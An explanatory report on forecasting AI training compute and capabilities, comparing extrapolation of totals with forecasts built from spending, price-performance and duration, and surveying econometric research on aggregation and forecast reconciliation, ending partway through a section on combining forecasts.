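# Bottom-up and top-down forecasting of AI capabilities and compute

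## What bottom-up and top-down forecasts of AI are

Most forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) concern a quantity that can be tracked over time, such as the computation used to train the largest models, the number of chips in data centres, or the best score on a test. Forecasters project such quantities in two broad ways. A top-down (or direct) forecast extends the history of the total without modelling its parts. A bottom-up forecast estimates the parts and then combines them. The choice also matters outside research. The European Union's AI Act uses an amount of training computation to identify models that may pose systemic risks, so predicting how many models this rule will cover requires a forecast of training computation.

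One question a forecast might answer is how much compute the largest training run will use in 2030. Compute means the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running an AI system, or the capacity to perform them. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s means the number of these operations per second. A training run is the long computation that fits a model to its data. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, counts only the final run, not the experiments before it.

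The top-down answer needs a starting point and a growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Five more years at that pace would multiply Grok 4's training compute by 5⁵, or 3,125, giving about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP in mid-2030. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives a range of about 5 × 10²⁹ to 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

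For the bottom-up answer, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) supplies three parts. Using the middle of its ranges, the arithmetic goes like this:

- Spending: in the median scenario, the developer of the largest model has a computing cluster worth $200 billion in 2030.
- Price-performance, the computing operations that a dollar of hardware buys: in 2023 an Nvidia H100, then the leading AI chip, cost about $34,000 with its share of servers and networking. It sustained perhaps 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in training. A dollar therefore bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Seven years of growth at 1.3 times a year raise that to about 9 × 10¹⁰.
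- Duration: a run of 100 days in 2025, lengthening by 13% a year, becomes one of about 184 days, or 16 million seconds.

Multiply the three and the result is about 2.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, less than a fifth of the top-down figure.

Breaking a forecast into parts helps locate the disagreement. With the same chips and the same duration, a run of 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP would need a cluster worth about $1.1 trillion, slightly more than the $1 trillion in Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario. Anyone who finds that cost absurd has reason to distrust the trend. But the estimates for the parts are also open to question. Epoch AI now estimates that price-performance has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, and if that rate held to 2030, the cluster would cost around $420 billion.

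The forecast also depends on the starting point. In *AI*, a newsletter post, Parekh (2026) relays a *New York Times* count that OpenAI used nearly 10²⁷ operations to train GPT-6 Astra. That is about twice the total for Grok 4 from about a year earlier, while the trend would have implied about five times. Four years of fivefold annual growth from GPT-6 Astra would reach only 6 × 10²⁹ operations. For this reason, forecasters usually fit a line through many runs, but they still have to decide which runs to include.

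### Growth rates and logarithms

A quantity that grows by a constant factor *g* each year has a constant doubling time of log 2 ÷ log *g* years. For fivefold annual growth, that is 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43 years, a little over five months.

The same logarithm gives a more convenient measure of growth. Log growth is the yearly change in a quantity's logarithm. In base ten, fivefold growth is 0.70 a year and tenfold growth is exactly 1, which people in the field call an order of magnitude. What makes the measure useful is that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If compute *C* equals spending *S* times price-performance *P* times duration *D*, then

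log *C* = log *S* + log *P* + log *D*,

and the log growth of *C* is the log growth of *S* plus that of *P* plus that of *D*. Factors that multiply have become terms that add.

Epoch AI's own trends give a quick check. Training cost has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year (0.54 in base-10 logs) and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49 (0.17). The logs sum to 0.72, which implies that compute grows by a factor of 5.2 a year, compared with a measured 5. Some of that agreement is luck, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023. This version has no separate term for duration. If cost means the price of the chip time a run uses, it already includes duration, and multiplying by duration would count it twice.

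Better algorithms add another factor. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, relative to a base year, so it triples when the compute needed falls to a third. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, where the compute needed to match its performance has since fallen about threefold a year. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which counts better algorithms as though they were extra hardware.

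Genewein and colleagues multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute per year. In base-10 logs, the factors are 0.18, 0.40 and 0.48, so algorithms account for nearly half of the growth. They are also the least certain factor. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year for existing estimates of algorithmic progress. Replacing the 3 with the low or high end of that range gives growth in effective compute of about 7 or 20 times a year. After four years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 75, even with the same assumptions about hardware and investment.

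### Sums, products and chains

The 2030 example is a product, but parts can fit together in other ways, and the arithmetic then behaves differently.

Total compute across companies is a sum. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used in December 2025, in H100 equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. Doubling SpaceXAI's capacity would raise the total, about 6.1 million, by 10%, whereas doubling any one factor of a product doubles the result. Capacity can also be added up by chip designer, as Emberson does in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

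Forecasting the parts of a total separately can produce impossible results, because a part cannot grow faster than the whole for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an example in which two companies hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's capacity triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in two and a half years, passes 80% in five, and would soon exceed 100%. At least one of the three growth rates therefore has to change. Statisticians call forecasts coherent when the parts add up to the total, and they call adjusting separate forecasts to make them coherent reconciliation.

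Multiplying separate forecasts imposes no such ceiling, and it has its own source of error that is harder to notice. Forecasts of spending, price-performance and training duration can be safely multiplied only if a change in one doesn't affect the others, or if the forecaster models how they interact. Epoch AI points out that heavy investment might speed up chip development, and that faster chip development might shorten training runs because old hardware would become less attractive sooner. Its model leaves out these interactions.

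In a chain, the result of one step is the input to the next. To forecast a score on some benchmark (a standard test for AI models), a forecaster might first predict an intermediate score from compute, then use that to predict the benchmark score. The intermediate score could be the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Combining that rate with Genewein and colleagues' figure of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute gives a very crude first link of about 14 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute.

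Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Ten times the effective compute would then raise the index to 188. For the second link, scores on a hypothetical benchmark might follow an S-shaped curve, with models scoring 23% at an index of 174, 50% at 180 and 83% at 188. If the first link's estimate is five points too high and the index reaches only 183, the benchmark score is 65% instead of 83%. If the estimate is five points too low, the score is 93%. An error of a given size in the index changes the benchmark score more where the curve is steeper.

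### Two meanings of "top-down"

Statisticians often use "top-down" to mean forecasting a total and then dividing it among the parts. Suppose that the five developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents triple to 18.4 million. OpenAI had 28% of the total in December 2025, so a top-down forecast in this sense would give it 28% of the new total, about 5.2 million. The result is a forecast of a part, and it is only as good as the assumption that shares stay constant.

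Epoch AI does something close to this when it projects model counts. It first estimates the largest training run of each future year, then spreads the year's other models below that maximum according to how training compute was distributed between 2010 and 2024, adjusting for how many models are close to the maximum. Using the distribution from a single unusual year instead can change the predicted number of models by up to a factor of two.

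In writing about AI, "top-down" more often means only extending the trend in the total, as in the fivefold-a-year calculation for 2030. This report uses the term in that sense from here on, unless otherwise noted.

### Inside and outside views

The distinction between top-down and bottom-up forecasts is different from the one between outside and inside views, though people sometimes treat them as the same. An inside view reasons from the particulars of a case, such as who is building what and what might stop them, while an outside view sets those particulars aside and looks at how similar cases turned out. A forecaster can take either view with or without splitting the quantity into parts.

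A bottom-up forecast can use an outside view for each of its parts. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI-safety centre, recommends roughly this approach. The forecaster first separates components such as compute growth and algorithmic progress, then looks for a reference class, a set of comparable historical cases, for each one. The simplest version averages three to five such cases to get a baseline.

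A top-down forecaster may also need detailed knowledge of what drives a total to choose which trend to extend. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since. Starting from a score of 174, four years at the slower rate leads to 198, and four years at the faster rate leads to 230. Both forecasts simply extend the total, but preferring the faster one means believing that reasoning models changed how progress happens and that the change will last.

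Interpreting a single data point takes the same kind of judgment. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which looks like a break in the trend. Epoch AI attributed the drop to market pressure, since scaling up the later stages of training would have taken more time and OpenAI probably chose not to wait. From these details about one company, Epoch AI expected the total training compute of the next flagship model to exceed GPT-4.5's again. The compute count for GPT-6 Astra, about double that of the largest run known before it, supports that forecast.

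### Why forecasters want both

A top-down forecast is quick and needs only one series of data. It also captures the effects of causes nobody has thought to list, because past totals already reflect them. But past totals don't reveal limits that growth has not yet reached. For example, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit that the trend reaches around 2027. After that, either compute grows more slowly or developers add chips faster, and extrapolating from past totals cannot show which will happen.

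Forecasters can also measure some components when they can't measure the total. Epoch AI has only limited data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025, because companies publish less. Spending is easier to track. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists an estimate that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026.

A forecast built from parts also lets a forecaster answer "what if" questions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, argue that decision-makers have made too little use of forecasts, partly because a probability alone doesn't show them what their own choices would change. They want forecasts that show how the outcome would change under different investment or policy. A forecast with a term for investment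 can show the effect of investment directly. In the 2030 example, Epoch AI's conservative scenario of a $30 billion cluster gives about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and its $1 trillion scenario gives about 1.4 × 10³⁰, with everything else the same.

In practice, most forecasts combine the two approaches. To get the $200 billion spending figure in Epoch AI's median scenario, the researchers first extended past spending, which had roughly tripled each year, and compared the result with the guesses of 13 staff members. They then cut the figure from roughly $300 billion because they found that all the projected training runs would together need an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030. The bottom-up forecast therefore includes a top-down forecast of spending, along with some judgment and a check on electricity use.

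An earlier analysis by Epoch AI started from the total instead. It extrapolated growth of about fourfold a year to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, then estimated how large a run each of four constraints would permit. Electricity, with training spread over many US sites, allowed 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Chip manufacturing allowed 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰, and training data 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³². Unavoidable delays inside the computation capped a run at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³². The lowest of these limits determines the largest possible run. Epoch AI concluded that the trend could probably continue to 2030, and that power would be the first constraint to stop it.

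## When forecasting the parts beats forecasting the total

Splitting a forecast into parts does not by itself change the result. Suppose a forecaster has yearly figures for training compute and for all the factors that multiply to give it. The forecaster takes logs, fits a straight line to each factor by least squares (minimizing the sum of squared gaps between the line and the data), extends the lines and adds up the results. If all the lines use the same dates and weights, this forecast is identical to the one from a line fitted directly to the log of compute.

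The proof is short. Write *y*ₜ for log compute at date *t*, and *x*₁ₜ, *x*₂ₜ and so on for the logs of the factors, which sum to *y*ₜ. The least-squares slope of any series is a sum of its values times multipliers *k*ₜ = *w*ₜ(*t* − *t̄*) ÷ Σ*w*ₛ(*s* − *t̄*)², which depend only on the dates, their weighted average *t̄* and the weights *w*. Therefore

slope(*y*) = Σ*k*ₜ*y*ₜ = Σ*k*ₜ(*x*₁ₜ + *x*₂ₜ + …) = slope(*x*₁) + slope(*x*₂) + …

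The intercepts add up in the same way. Some invented figures, in base-10 logs relative to year 0, show it at work:

| | Spending | Price-performance | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Year 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Year 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Year 3 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Slope of fitted line | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Forecast for year 5 | 2.55 | 0.88 | 3.43 |

Both methods forecast that compute in year 5 will be about 2,700 times its year-0 level. Their agreement isn't evidence that the forecast is right, because they would agree just as exactly if the trend were about to change.

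A bottom-up forecast therefore differs from a top-down one only when the forecaster adds something. The addition can be accidental, such as a different data window. If the price-performance record above began in year 1, its slope would be 0.20 instead of 0.18, and the year-5 forecast for compute would rise by 13%. It can also be deliberate. A forecaster might put a ceiling on one factor. If training runs stopped getting longer, for example, compute would lose a third of its log growth and grow roughly threefold a year instead of fivefold. A forecaster might also model an interaction, such as investment speeding up chip development. This matters mainly when investment departs from its past trend, since the past trend in chips already includes the effect of past investment. Or the forecaster may know something that isn't in the data, like the construction schedule of a chip factory.

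### How errors combine

Each addition brings its own error, and what matters is how the errors combine. If the errors average out to zero, their typical size depends on the variance, the average squared error:

Var(sum) = sum of the variances + 2 × sum of the covariances, with one covariance for each pair of parts.

The covariance of two errors is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. It is positive when the errors tend to go in the same direction.

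If three factors each have a standard error of 0.1 in log10 (about 26%) and their errors are independent, the variance of the sum of their logs is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, and the standard error is √0.03, or 0.17. If every pair of errors instead has a correlation of 0.5, each covariance is 0.005, so the variance is 0.03 + 2 × 0.015 = 0.06 and the standard error is 0.24. The correlation raises the typical error in compute from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.8.

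Now suppose a direct forecast of the total has a standard error of 0.2. It is less accurate than combining the three factor forecasts if their errors are independent, but more accurate if those errors have a correlation of 0.5. The two methods are equally accurate at a correlation of only about 0.17. Errors can also cancel, as when a forecaster overstates one factor by exactly as much as they understate another and still gets the product right.

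These are correlations between forecast errors, not between the parts themselves. Two prices that rise and fall together can still have nearly independent forecast errors if the forecasts account for what makes both prices move.

### The arguments for each side

Economists have disagreed about this since at least 1960, when Grunfeld and Griliches published *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* They reported two cases in which an equation for a total had more explanatory power than the equations for its parts. Zellner (2009), in *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*, recounts that Robert Solow cited their article approvingly, even though it went against the belief in disaggregation, which Solow called one of the profession's "deep-seated prejudices".

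Aggregation can help when the equations for the parts are badly specified. Suppose business confidence accounts for 10% of the variance of investment at each of 100 firms, and the rest is independent from firm to firm. When the firms are added together, the independent movements largely cancel, so confidence accounts for 92% of the variance of the total. An economist studying one firm at a time could easily mistake the effect of confidence for noise and leave it out. Omitting it from all 100 equations adds up to a large error, but an economist studying the total would be unlikely to miss it.

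Explanatory power is a weaker test than forecasting because it measures how well an equation fits data the economist already has. Pakes (1979), in *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems*, noted that measurement errors can also produce this kind of result. If the figures for single firms are unreliable, adding them up cancels out some of the errors.

The opposing argument is that adding up the data loses information. Nixtla's software documentation credits the bottom-up method to *Data Aggregation and Information Loss* (1968), by Orcutt, Watts and Edwards. The loss is easiest to see when the parts grow at different rates. Say a total of 100 consists of a slow part of 80 that grows by half each year and a fast part of 20 that triples. A year earlier the total was 60, so it has grown by two-thirds. Four more years at that rate take it to about 770. Extending the two parts separately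 gives 405 and 1,620, or 2,025 in total. The least-squares identity doesn't make the two forecasts agree here, because the log of a sum is not the sum of the logs. The larger forecast is better if the fast part can keep tripling, but someone looking only at the total would not think to ask whether it can.

One worry about disaggregated data was that the parts might behave too differently for economists to pool them in one sample. A follow-up article, *Should Aggregate Prior to Estimation Be the Rule?* (1969), addressed this problem and still favoured disaggregated data.

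### What theory guarantees

*Forecasting Nonlinear Aggregates and Aggregates with Time-varying Weights* (Lütkepohl, 2010) gives the conditions under which the parts are informative about the total. If the forecaster knows the process that generates the data, including its coefficients, adding the history of the parts to the history of the total cannot increase the expected squared error of the best forecast, because the forecaster can ignore the added history if it doesn't help.

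Forecasting the parts separately helps when their deviations from average persist to different degrees. Suppose this month's total is 10 units above its average. If the excess comes from a part that carries 90% of any deviation into the next month, the forecast for next month is 9 units above average. If it comes from a part that carries over only 10%, the forecast is 1 unit above average. The total's own history can give only partial clues about which part caused the excess. If both parts carry over 80%, the forecast is 8 units above average either way, and knowing the parts adds nothing. For independent parts with fixed weights, Lütkepohl's condition for the parts-based and total-based forecasts to be equal is that all the parts share the same pattern of persistence.

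This guarantee does not cover the most common bottom-up method, which predicts each part from its own past and adds up the results. For example, a shop's printer sales might vary at random from month to month, while its ink sales repeat the same variation a month later. Neither product's past sales help predict its future sales, so separate forecasts can do no better than predicting the average. But in the total, good months tend to follow good months. With a long enough record, a forecast from the total alone has half the error variance of the summed forecasts. A model that includes both series would also capture the pattern.

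The guarantee also fails when the forecaster has to estimate the process, as forecasters always do in practice. To test how much this matters, Lütkepohl simulated totals made of five independent parts, running 5,000 simulations for each design. He compared a model of the total alone with models that also included one or more of the parts.

- When all five parts had the same persistence, 0.8, including parts made the forecasts worse, and each extra part increased the damage. Lengthening the sample from 100 to 250 observations made the losses much smaller.
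- When persistence ranged from 0.3 to 0.95, parts helped one-step forecasts from simple models, and two parts worked best. In models that looked back four periods, anything beyond one part did more harm than good.
- When some parts tended to reverse their movements and others to continue them, even the largest model beat the total alone one step ahead. Six steps ahead there was little left to gain.

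The number of coefficients explains most of this. A model of the total that uses the previous four periods has five coefficients, including the constant. A joint model of the total and five parts that also uses four periods has 25 coefficients in each of its six equations, or 150 altogether, which is a lot to estimate from a sample of 100 periods.

Lütkepohl found a similar pattern in euro-area unemployment between 1995 and 2008. Adding the German rate to a model of the overall rate substantially improved its forecasts of the overall rate. Adding the French, Spanish and Italian rates as well made the forecasts substantially worse than they were with only the German rate added.

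### Putting the parts into the total's model

Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, proposed forecasting the total directly but including past values of the parts among the predictors. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so given the same information, the best forecast of the total equals the sum of the best forecasts of its parts. The improvement therefore comes from knowing the parts' past values, and the forecaster doesn't need to predict their future values. Forecasting the total directly also avoids having to predict the weights, such as the share of household spending that goes on food.

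Changes in the economy can undo the benefit of using the parts. Hendry and Hubrich show that shifts in the weights, in the correlations among the parts, and in how strongly each part affects the total all favour a model that uses only the total. Such a model has fewer relationships that can go out of date.

Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, attribute differences in accuracy between the methods to wrongly specified models and uncertain estimates. They recommend either selecting a few parts or condensing the parts into a smaller number of variables. According to the 2010 working-paper version, including the parts in the model of the total improved forecasts in simulations, and forecasts of US inflation before and after 1984 supported this result.

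### Tests on inflation and sales

Consumer prices are well suited to testing this because statistical offices publish the parts and their weights along with the total. Hendry and Hubrich (2006) used monthly euro-area prices from 1992 to 2001, divided into unprocessed food, processed food, industrial goods, energy and services. They fitted models to data up to January 1998, made forecasts, then added a month of data and repeated the process up to December 2000. The simplest models, autoregressions, predict a series from its own recent values.

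One month ahead, summing forecasts of the five parts was almost as accurate as forecasting total inflation directly. The root mean square errors were 0.139 percentage points of annual inflation for the sum and 0.137 for the direct forecast. Twelve months ahead, the direct forecast was clearly better, with an error of 0.740 against 0.880. A joint model of the five parts, which had many coefficients, had an error of 1.402. Adding all five parts to the model of the total gave an error of 0.800, which was better than summing separate forecasts but worse than using the total alone.

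This happened partly because shocks pushed several prices in the same direction, so the errors did not cancel. Some of the parts were also very hard to predict. The spending weights changed too. Energy's weight fell by 6.5% in 1999, then rose by 3.4% in 2000 and 5.6% in 2001.

The result is less solid than it appears. The year-long forecasts from the 36 starting points overlap so much that they amount to only a few independent tests. When Hendry and Hubrich used a different rule for choosing how many past months to include in the autoregressions, the summed forecast was slightly more accurate, at 0.904 against 0.921.

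Bermingham and D'Agostino (2010), in *Understanding and Forecasting Aggregate and Disaggregate Price Dynamics*, reached the opposite conclusion. They forecast US inflation from 1995 to 2009 using quarterly data going back to 1959, dividing consumer prices into 3, 15, 50 or 169 parts. They compared every method with a benchmark that assumes inflation will stay at its rate over the past year. In the table, a figure below 1 means the method's error was smaller than the benchmark's. The last two columns show results for autoregressions with an added "common factor", a single series that summarises what the 169 prices have in common.

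| Quarters ahead | Total | 15 parts | 169 parts | Total with common factor | 169 parts with common factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 1.23 |

Forecasting fifteen parts beat forecasting the total throughout, but with plain autoregressions the finest split was the worst of all two years ahead. US prices move together, with an average correlation of 0.39 between the 169 series. Plain autoregressions don't model this shared movement, so it ends up in the errors, which then add up in the same direction. Once the common factor accounted for it, the finest split became the best of the five. The shared errors make up the covariance term of the error formula, and the improvement shows that a forecaster can sometimes reduce that term by modelling the shared cause. However, none of the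 five methods beat the benchmark two years ahead.

In the euro area, where the average correlation among 32 price series was only 0.11, plain autoregressions were enough for the sum of the 32 forecasts to beat a direct forecast of the total. Six months ahead, the error ratio was 0.52 for the sum and 0.96 for the direct forecast. Twelve months ahead, the ratios were 0.46 and 0.64.

The two studies of the same price index disagree. Bermingham and D'Agostino suspect that earlier studies favoured forecasting the total because they had little data and used only five parts. Those limits cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Bermingham and D'Agostino's own five-part split also beat the direct forecast, with a ratio of 0.54 at six months, and their first euro-area models were fitted to six years of data, about as much as Hendry and Hubrich's. The years tested and the way each pair built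 its models probably matter as much.

Studies disagree on whether summing forecasts of the parts is more accurate than forecasting the total directly. Boaretto and Medeiros (2023), in *Forecasting inflation using disaggregates and machine learning*, cite eight papers that favour summing and three that find it doesn't necessarily help. They tested both approaches on Brazilian inflation from January 2014 to June 2022, using machine-learning methods that can handle many predictors. At many horizons, the summed forecasts were about as accurate as the direct ones and as a survey of professional forecasters.

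Companies face the same choice when they forecast sales by product. *A Multi-Phase Approach for Product Hierarchy Forecasting in Supply Chain Management* (2020) also describes mixed results there. In one study it reviews, the two approaches performed about equally when demand for every product followed the same process with the same coefficients, much as Lütkepohl's condition implies. Data for single products are also noisier than data for a whole company. *Reconciling forecasts of infant mortality rates at national and sub-national levels* (2016) concludes from earlier work that summing forecasts of the parts generally works well when the signal in the parts is strong relative to the noise, but can perform badly when the data for the parts are noisy or incomplete.

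### Conditions a forecaster can check

Forecasters can use a backtest to check most of what separates the successes from the failures before they rely on a split. They fit each method to earlier data and score it on later data.

The parts have to be predictable, meaning that each part's forecast should beat a simple rule such as "no change" at the horizon that matters. Forecasting US prices from 169 parts beat forecasting the total directly at one quarter ahead but lost at eight quarters, so a test at the wrong horizon can pick the wrong method.

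For a split to help, the parts' shares of the total should be changing predictably. If every part grows at the same rate, the total does too, and forecasting the parts separately adds work without improving the forecast. If a small part is growing much faster than the rest, the total's growth will speed up as that part's share rises, and a forecast that assumes a steady trend in the total will miss this. Erratic shares count against splitting because they make the weights hard to forecast.

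For the sum of the parts to beat a direct forecast of the total, the errors of the parts should be weakly correlated. A backtest gives a series of errors for each part, and the forecaster can use their variances and correlations to calculate the error of the sum and compare it with the error of the direct forecast. Methods such as minimum-trace reconciliation use the same error estimates to combine the two forecasts, so the forecaster doesn't always have to choose between them.

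All of these checks need data, and AI forecasters often have very little. A yearly series that began in 2020 has only seven points by 2026. If seven pairs of errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation is about −0.4 to 0.9. For the three factors with errors of 0.1 each, the combined error could then be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.29. The forecaster then has to judge the correlation by asking what could cause errors in several factors at once. A collapse in AI investment, for example, would cut spending on chips and might also slow the development of better ones.

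## Reconciling forecasts of the parts with a forecast of the total

A forecaster who predicts a total directly and also predicts its parts will usually get two different answers. Suppose one analyst extrapolates training compute and expects log growth of 0.65 a year in base-10 logs, or about 4.5-fold. A colleague expects spending to grow by 0.40 a year, and another expects price-performance to grow by 0.15. Those two add up to 0.55, or about 3.5-fold. After five years, the direct forecast puts compute at about 1,800 times its starting level, while the parts put it at about 560 times. (The figures are invented, and spending here already includes the duration of a run.)

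These forecasts are incoherent. Compute growth has to equal the sum of the other two, so the three forecasts cannot all be right. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in companies when regional teams forecast their own sales while a central office forecasts the national figure. A single team can also produce incoherent forecasts by using different data or models for each series. Reconciliation adjusts all the forecasts instead of discarding some of them.

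### The matrices S and G

Most reconciliation methods have the form

reconciled forecasts = S × G × base forecasts.

The base forecasts are the separate, incoherent ones, stacked in a column: 0.65, 0.40 and 0.15. The matrix G turns these three numbers into two revised forecasts, one for each part. The matrix S then adds the revised parts to get the total and passes the parts through unchanged. For compute, S is:

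| | Spending | Price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1 | 1 |
| Spending | 1 | 0 |
| Price-performance | 0 | 1 |

S encodes the identity, so the result is coherent whatever G is. G decides how much weight each base forecast gets. (Some papers write P for G.) The two traditional methods each use only some of the forecasts, as Aikawa, Yoshitake and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*, show by writing out their matrices. In the compute example, the rows of G are:

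| Revised forecast | Weight on direct compute forecast | Weight on spending forecast | Weight on price-performance forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up: spending | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom-up: price-performance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-down sharing: spending | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-down sharing: price-performance | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom-up G does not use the direct forecast of 0.65. Top-down sharing, which is what statisticians mean by "top-down", divides the 0.65 among the parts in fixed proportions, often historical averages, without using the forecasts of the parts. If spending has accounted for 73% of past log growth, sharing gives 0.473 for spending and 0.177 for price-performance.

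Sharing can also make unbiased forecasts biased. A forecast is unbiased if its errors average out to zero, and reconciliation keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased only if G times S equals the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The bottom-up G meets this condition, but the G for sharing does not. If spending grows by 0.30 a year and price-performance by 0.25, an unbiased direct forecast of the total averages 0.55, which sharing splits into 0.40 and 0.15. The forecasts of both parts are wrong on average, although the total is right. *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2024) cites earlier proofs that sharing always introduces bias.

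### Minimum-trace reconciliation

Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman proposed a way to choose G in 2019, and *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) calls it the current state of the art for reconciling point forecasts (single numbers rather than ranges). They looked for the G that makes the reconciled errors as small as possible while keeping the forecasts unbiased. If W is the covariance matrix of the base forecasts' errors, the reconciled errors have the covariance matrix S G W G′ S′. The entries on its diagonal are the error variances of the reconciled forecasts, and their sum is called the trace. The G with the smallest trace is

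G = (S′ W⁻¹ S)⁻¹ S′ W⁻¹.

- S is the matrix of the identity, as above, and S′ is S with its rows and columns swapped.
- W has the error variance of each base forecast on its diagonal, and the covariance of each pair of errors elsewhere.
- The superscript −1 marks an inverse, the matrix counterpart of dividing. Because the formula uses W⁻¹, a forecast with a large error variance gets little weight.

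The formula allows the errors to be correlated, but it assumes that the base forecasts are unbiased and that the forecaster knows W. If both assumptions hold, the same G also minimises the error variance of each series separately, so on average no forecast gets worse.

### A worked example

Let the direct compute forecast have a standard error of 0.10, the spending forecast 0.15 and the price-performance forecast 0.05. If the errors are independent, W has 0.01, 0.0225 and 0.0025 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Write *s* and *p* for the revised growth of spending and price-performance. The formula then comes down to two equations:

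144.4*s* + 100*p* = 82.8

100*s* + 500*p* = 125

The coefficients come from the inverse variances, which are 100 for compute, 44.4 for spending and 400 for price-performance. For instance, 144.4 is 100 + 44.4, and 82.8 is 100 × 0.65 + 44.4 × 0.40. The solution is *s* = 0.464 and *p* = 0.157, which add up to compute growth of 0.621, or 4.2 times a year.

When the errors are independent, a shortcut is to divide the gap between the direct forecast and the sum of the parts among the forecasts in proportion to their variances. Here the gap is 0.10 and the variances sum to 0.035, so the compute forecast moves down by 29% of the gap, the spending forecast moves up by 64% and the price-performance forecast moves up by 7%. The spending forecast changes most because it was the least certain.

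Li and colleagues prove that minimum-trace reconciliation is equivalent to Bates and Granger's 1969 method for averaging different forecasts of the same quantity. Spending growth is forecast directly at 0.40, but subtracting price-performance from the direct compute forecast gives a second forecast of 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50. Its error variance is 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125, against 0.0225 for the first. Weighting the two inversely to their variances gives 36% of 0.40 plus 64% of 0.50, which is again 0.464. Treating reconciliation as an average also makes its results easier to explain to managers in a large company, who may reasonably ask why forecasts for unrelated products can change the forecast for bottled water in one shop.

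The choice of W matters more for the parts than for the total, as this comparison of methods on the same three forecasts shows. Ordinary least squares assumes that all the errors are independent and equally large. Structural scaling assumes that the parts' errors are independent and equally large, and that the total's error variance is the sum of theirs.

| Method | Compute | Spending | Price-performance |
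|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 0.550 | 0.400 | 0.150 |
| Top-down sharing | 0.650 | 0.473 | 0.177 |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.617 | 0.433 | 0.183 |
| Structural scaling | 0.600 | 0.425 | 0.175 |
| Minimum trace, independent errors | 0.621 | 0.464 | 0.157 |

Reconciliation also reduces the forecasts' calculated standard errors, from 0.100 to 0.085 for compute and from 0.150 to 0.090 for spending. The reduction for spending is large because the direct compute forecast and a good price-performance forecast together imply a fairly precise estimate of spending.

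Reconciliation spreads bias in the same way. Suppose the direct forecast is 0.10 too high because it extrapolates past a limit that growth has not yet reached. The reconciled compute forecast is still 0.071 too high, and the spending forecast, which was unbiased, gains an error of 0.064. If the stated standard errors are right, the gap should typically be about √0.035, or 0.19, so a gap of 0.10 is unremarkable. A gap of 0.40 would be more than twice the expected size, which suggests a mistake that the forecaster should look for before averaging.

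### When the parts add nothing

The direct forecast and the parts may share errors, for instance because both rest on the same compute estimates. Let *v* be the error variance of the direct forecast, *u* that of the summed forecast and *c* the covariance between the two errors. The best weight on the summed forecast is

(*v* − *c*) ÷ (*v* + *u* − 2*c*).

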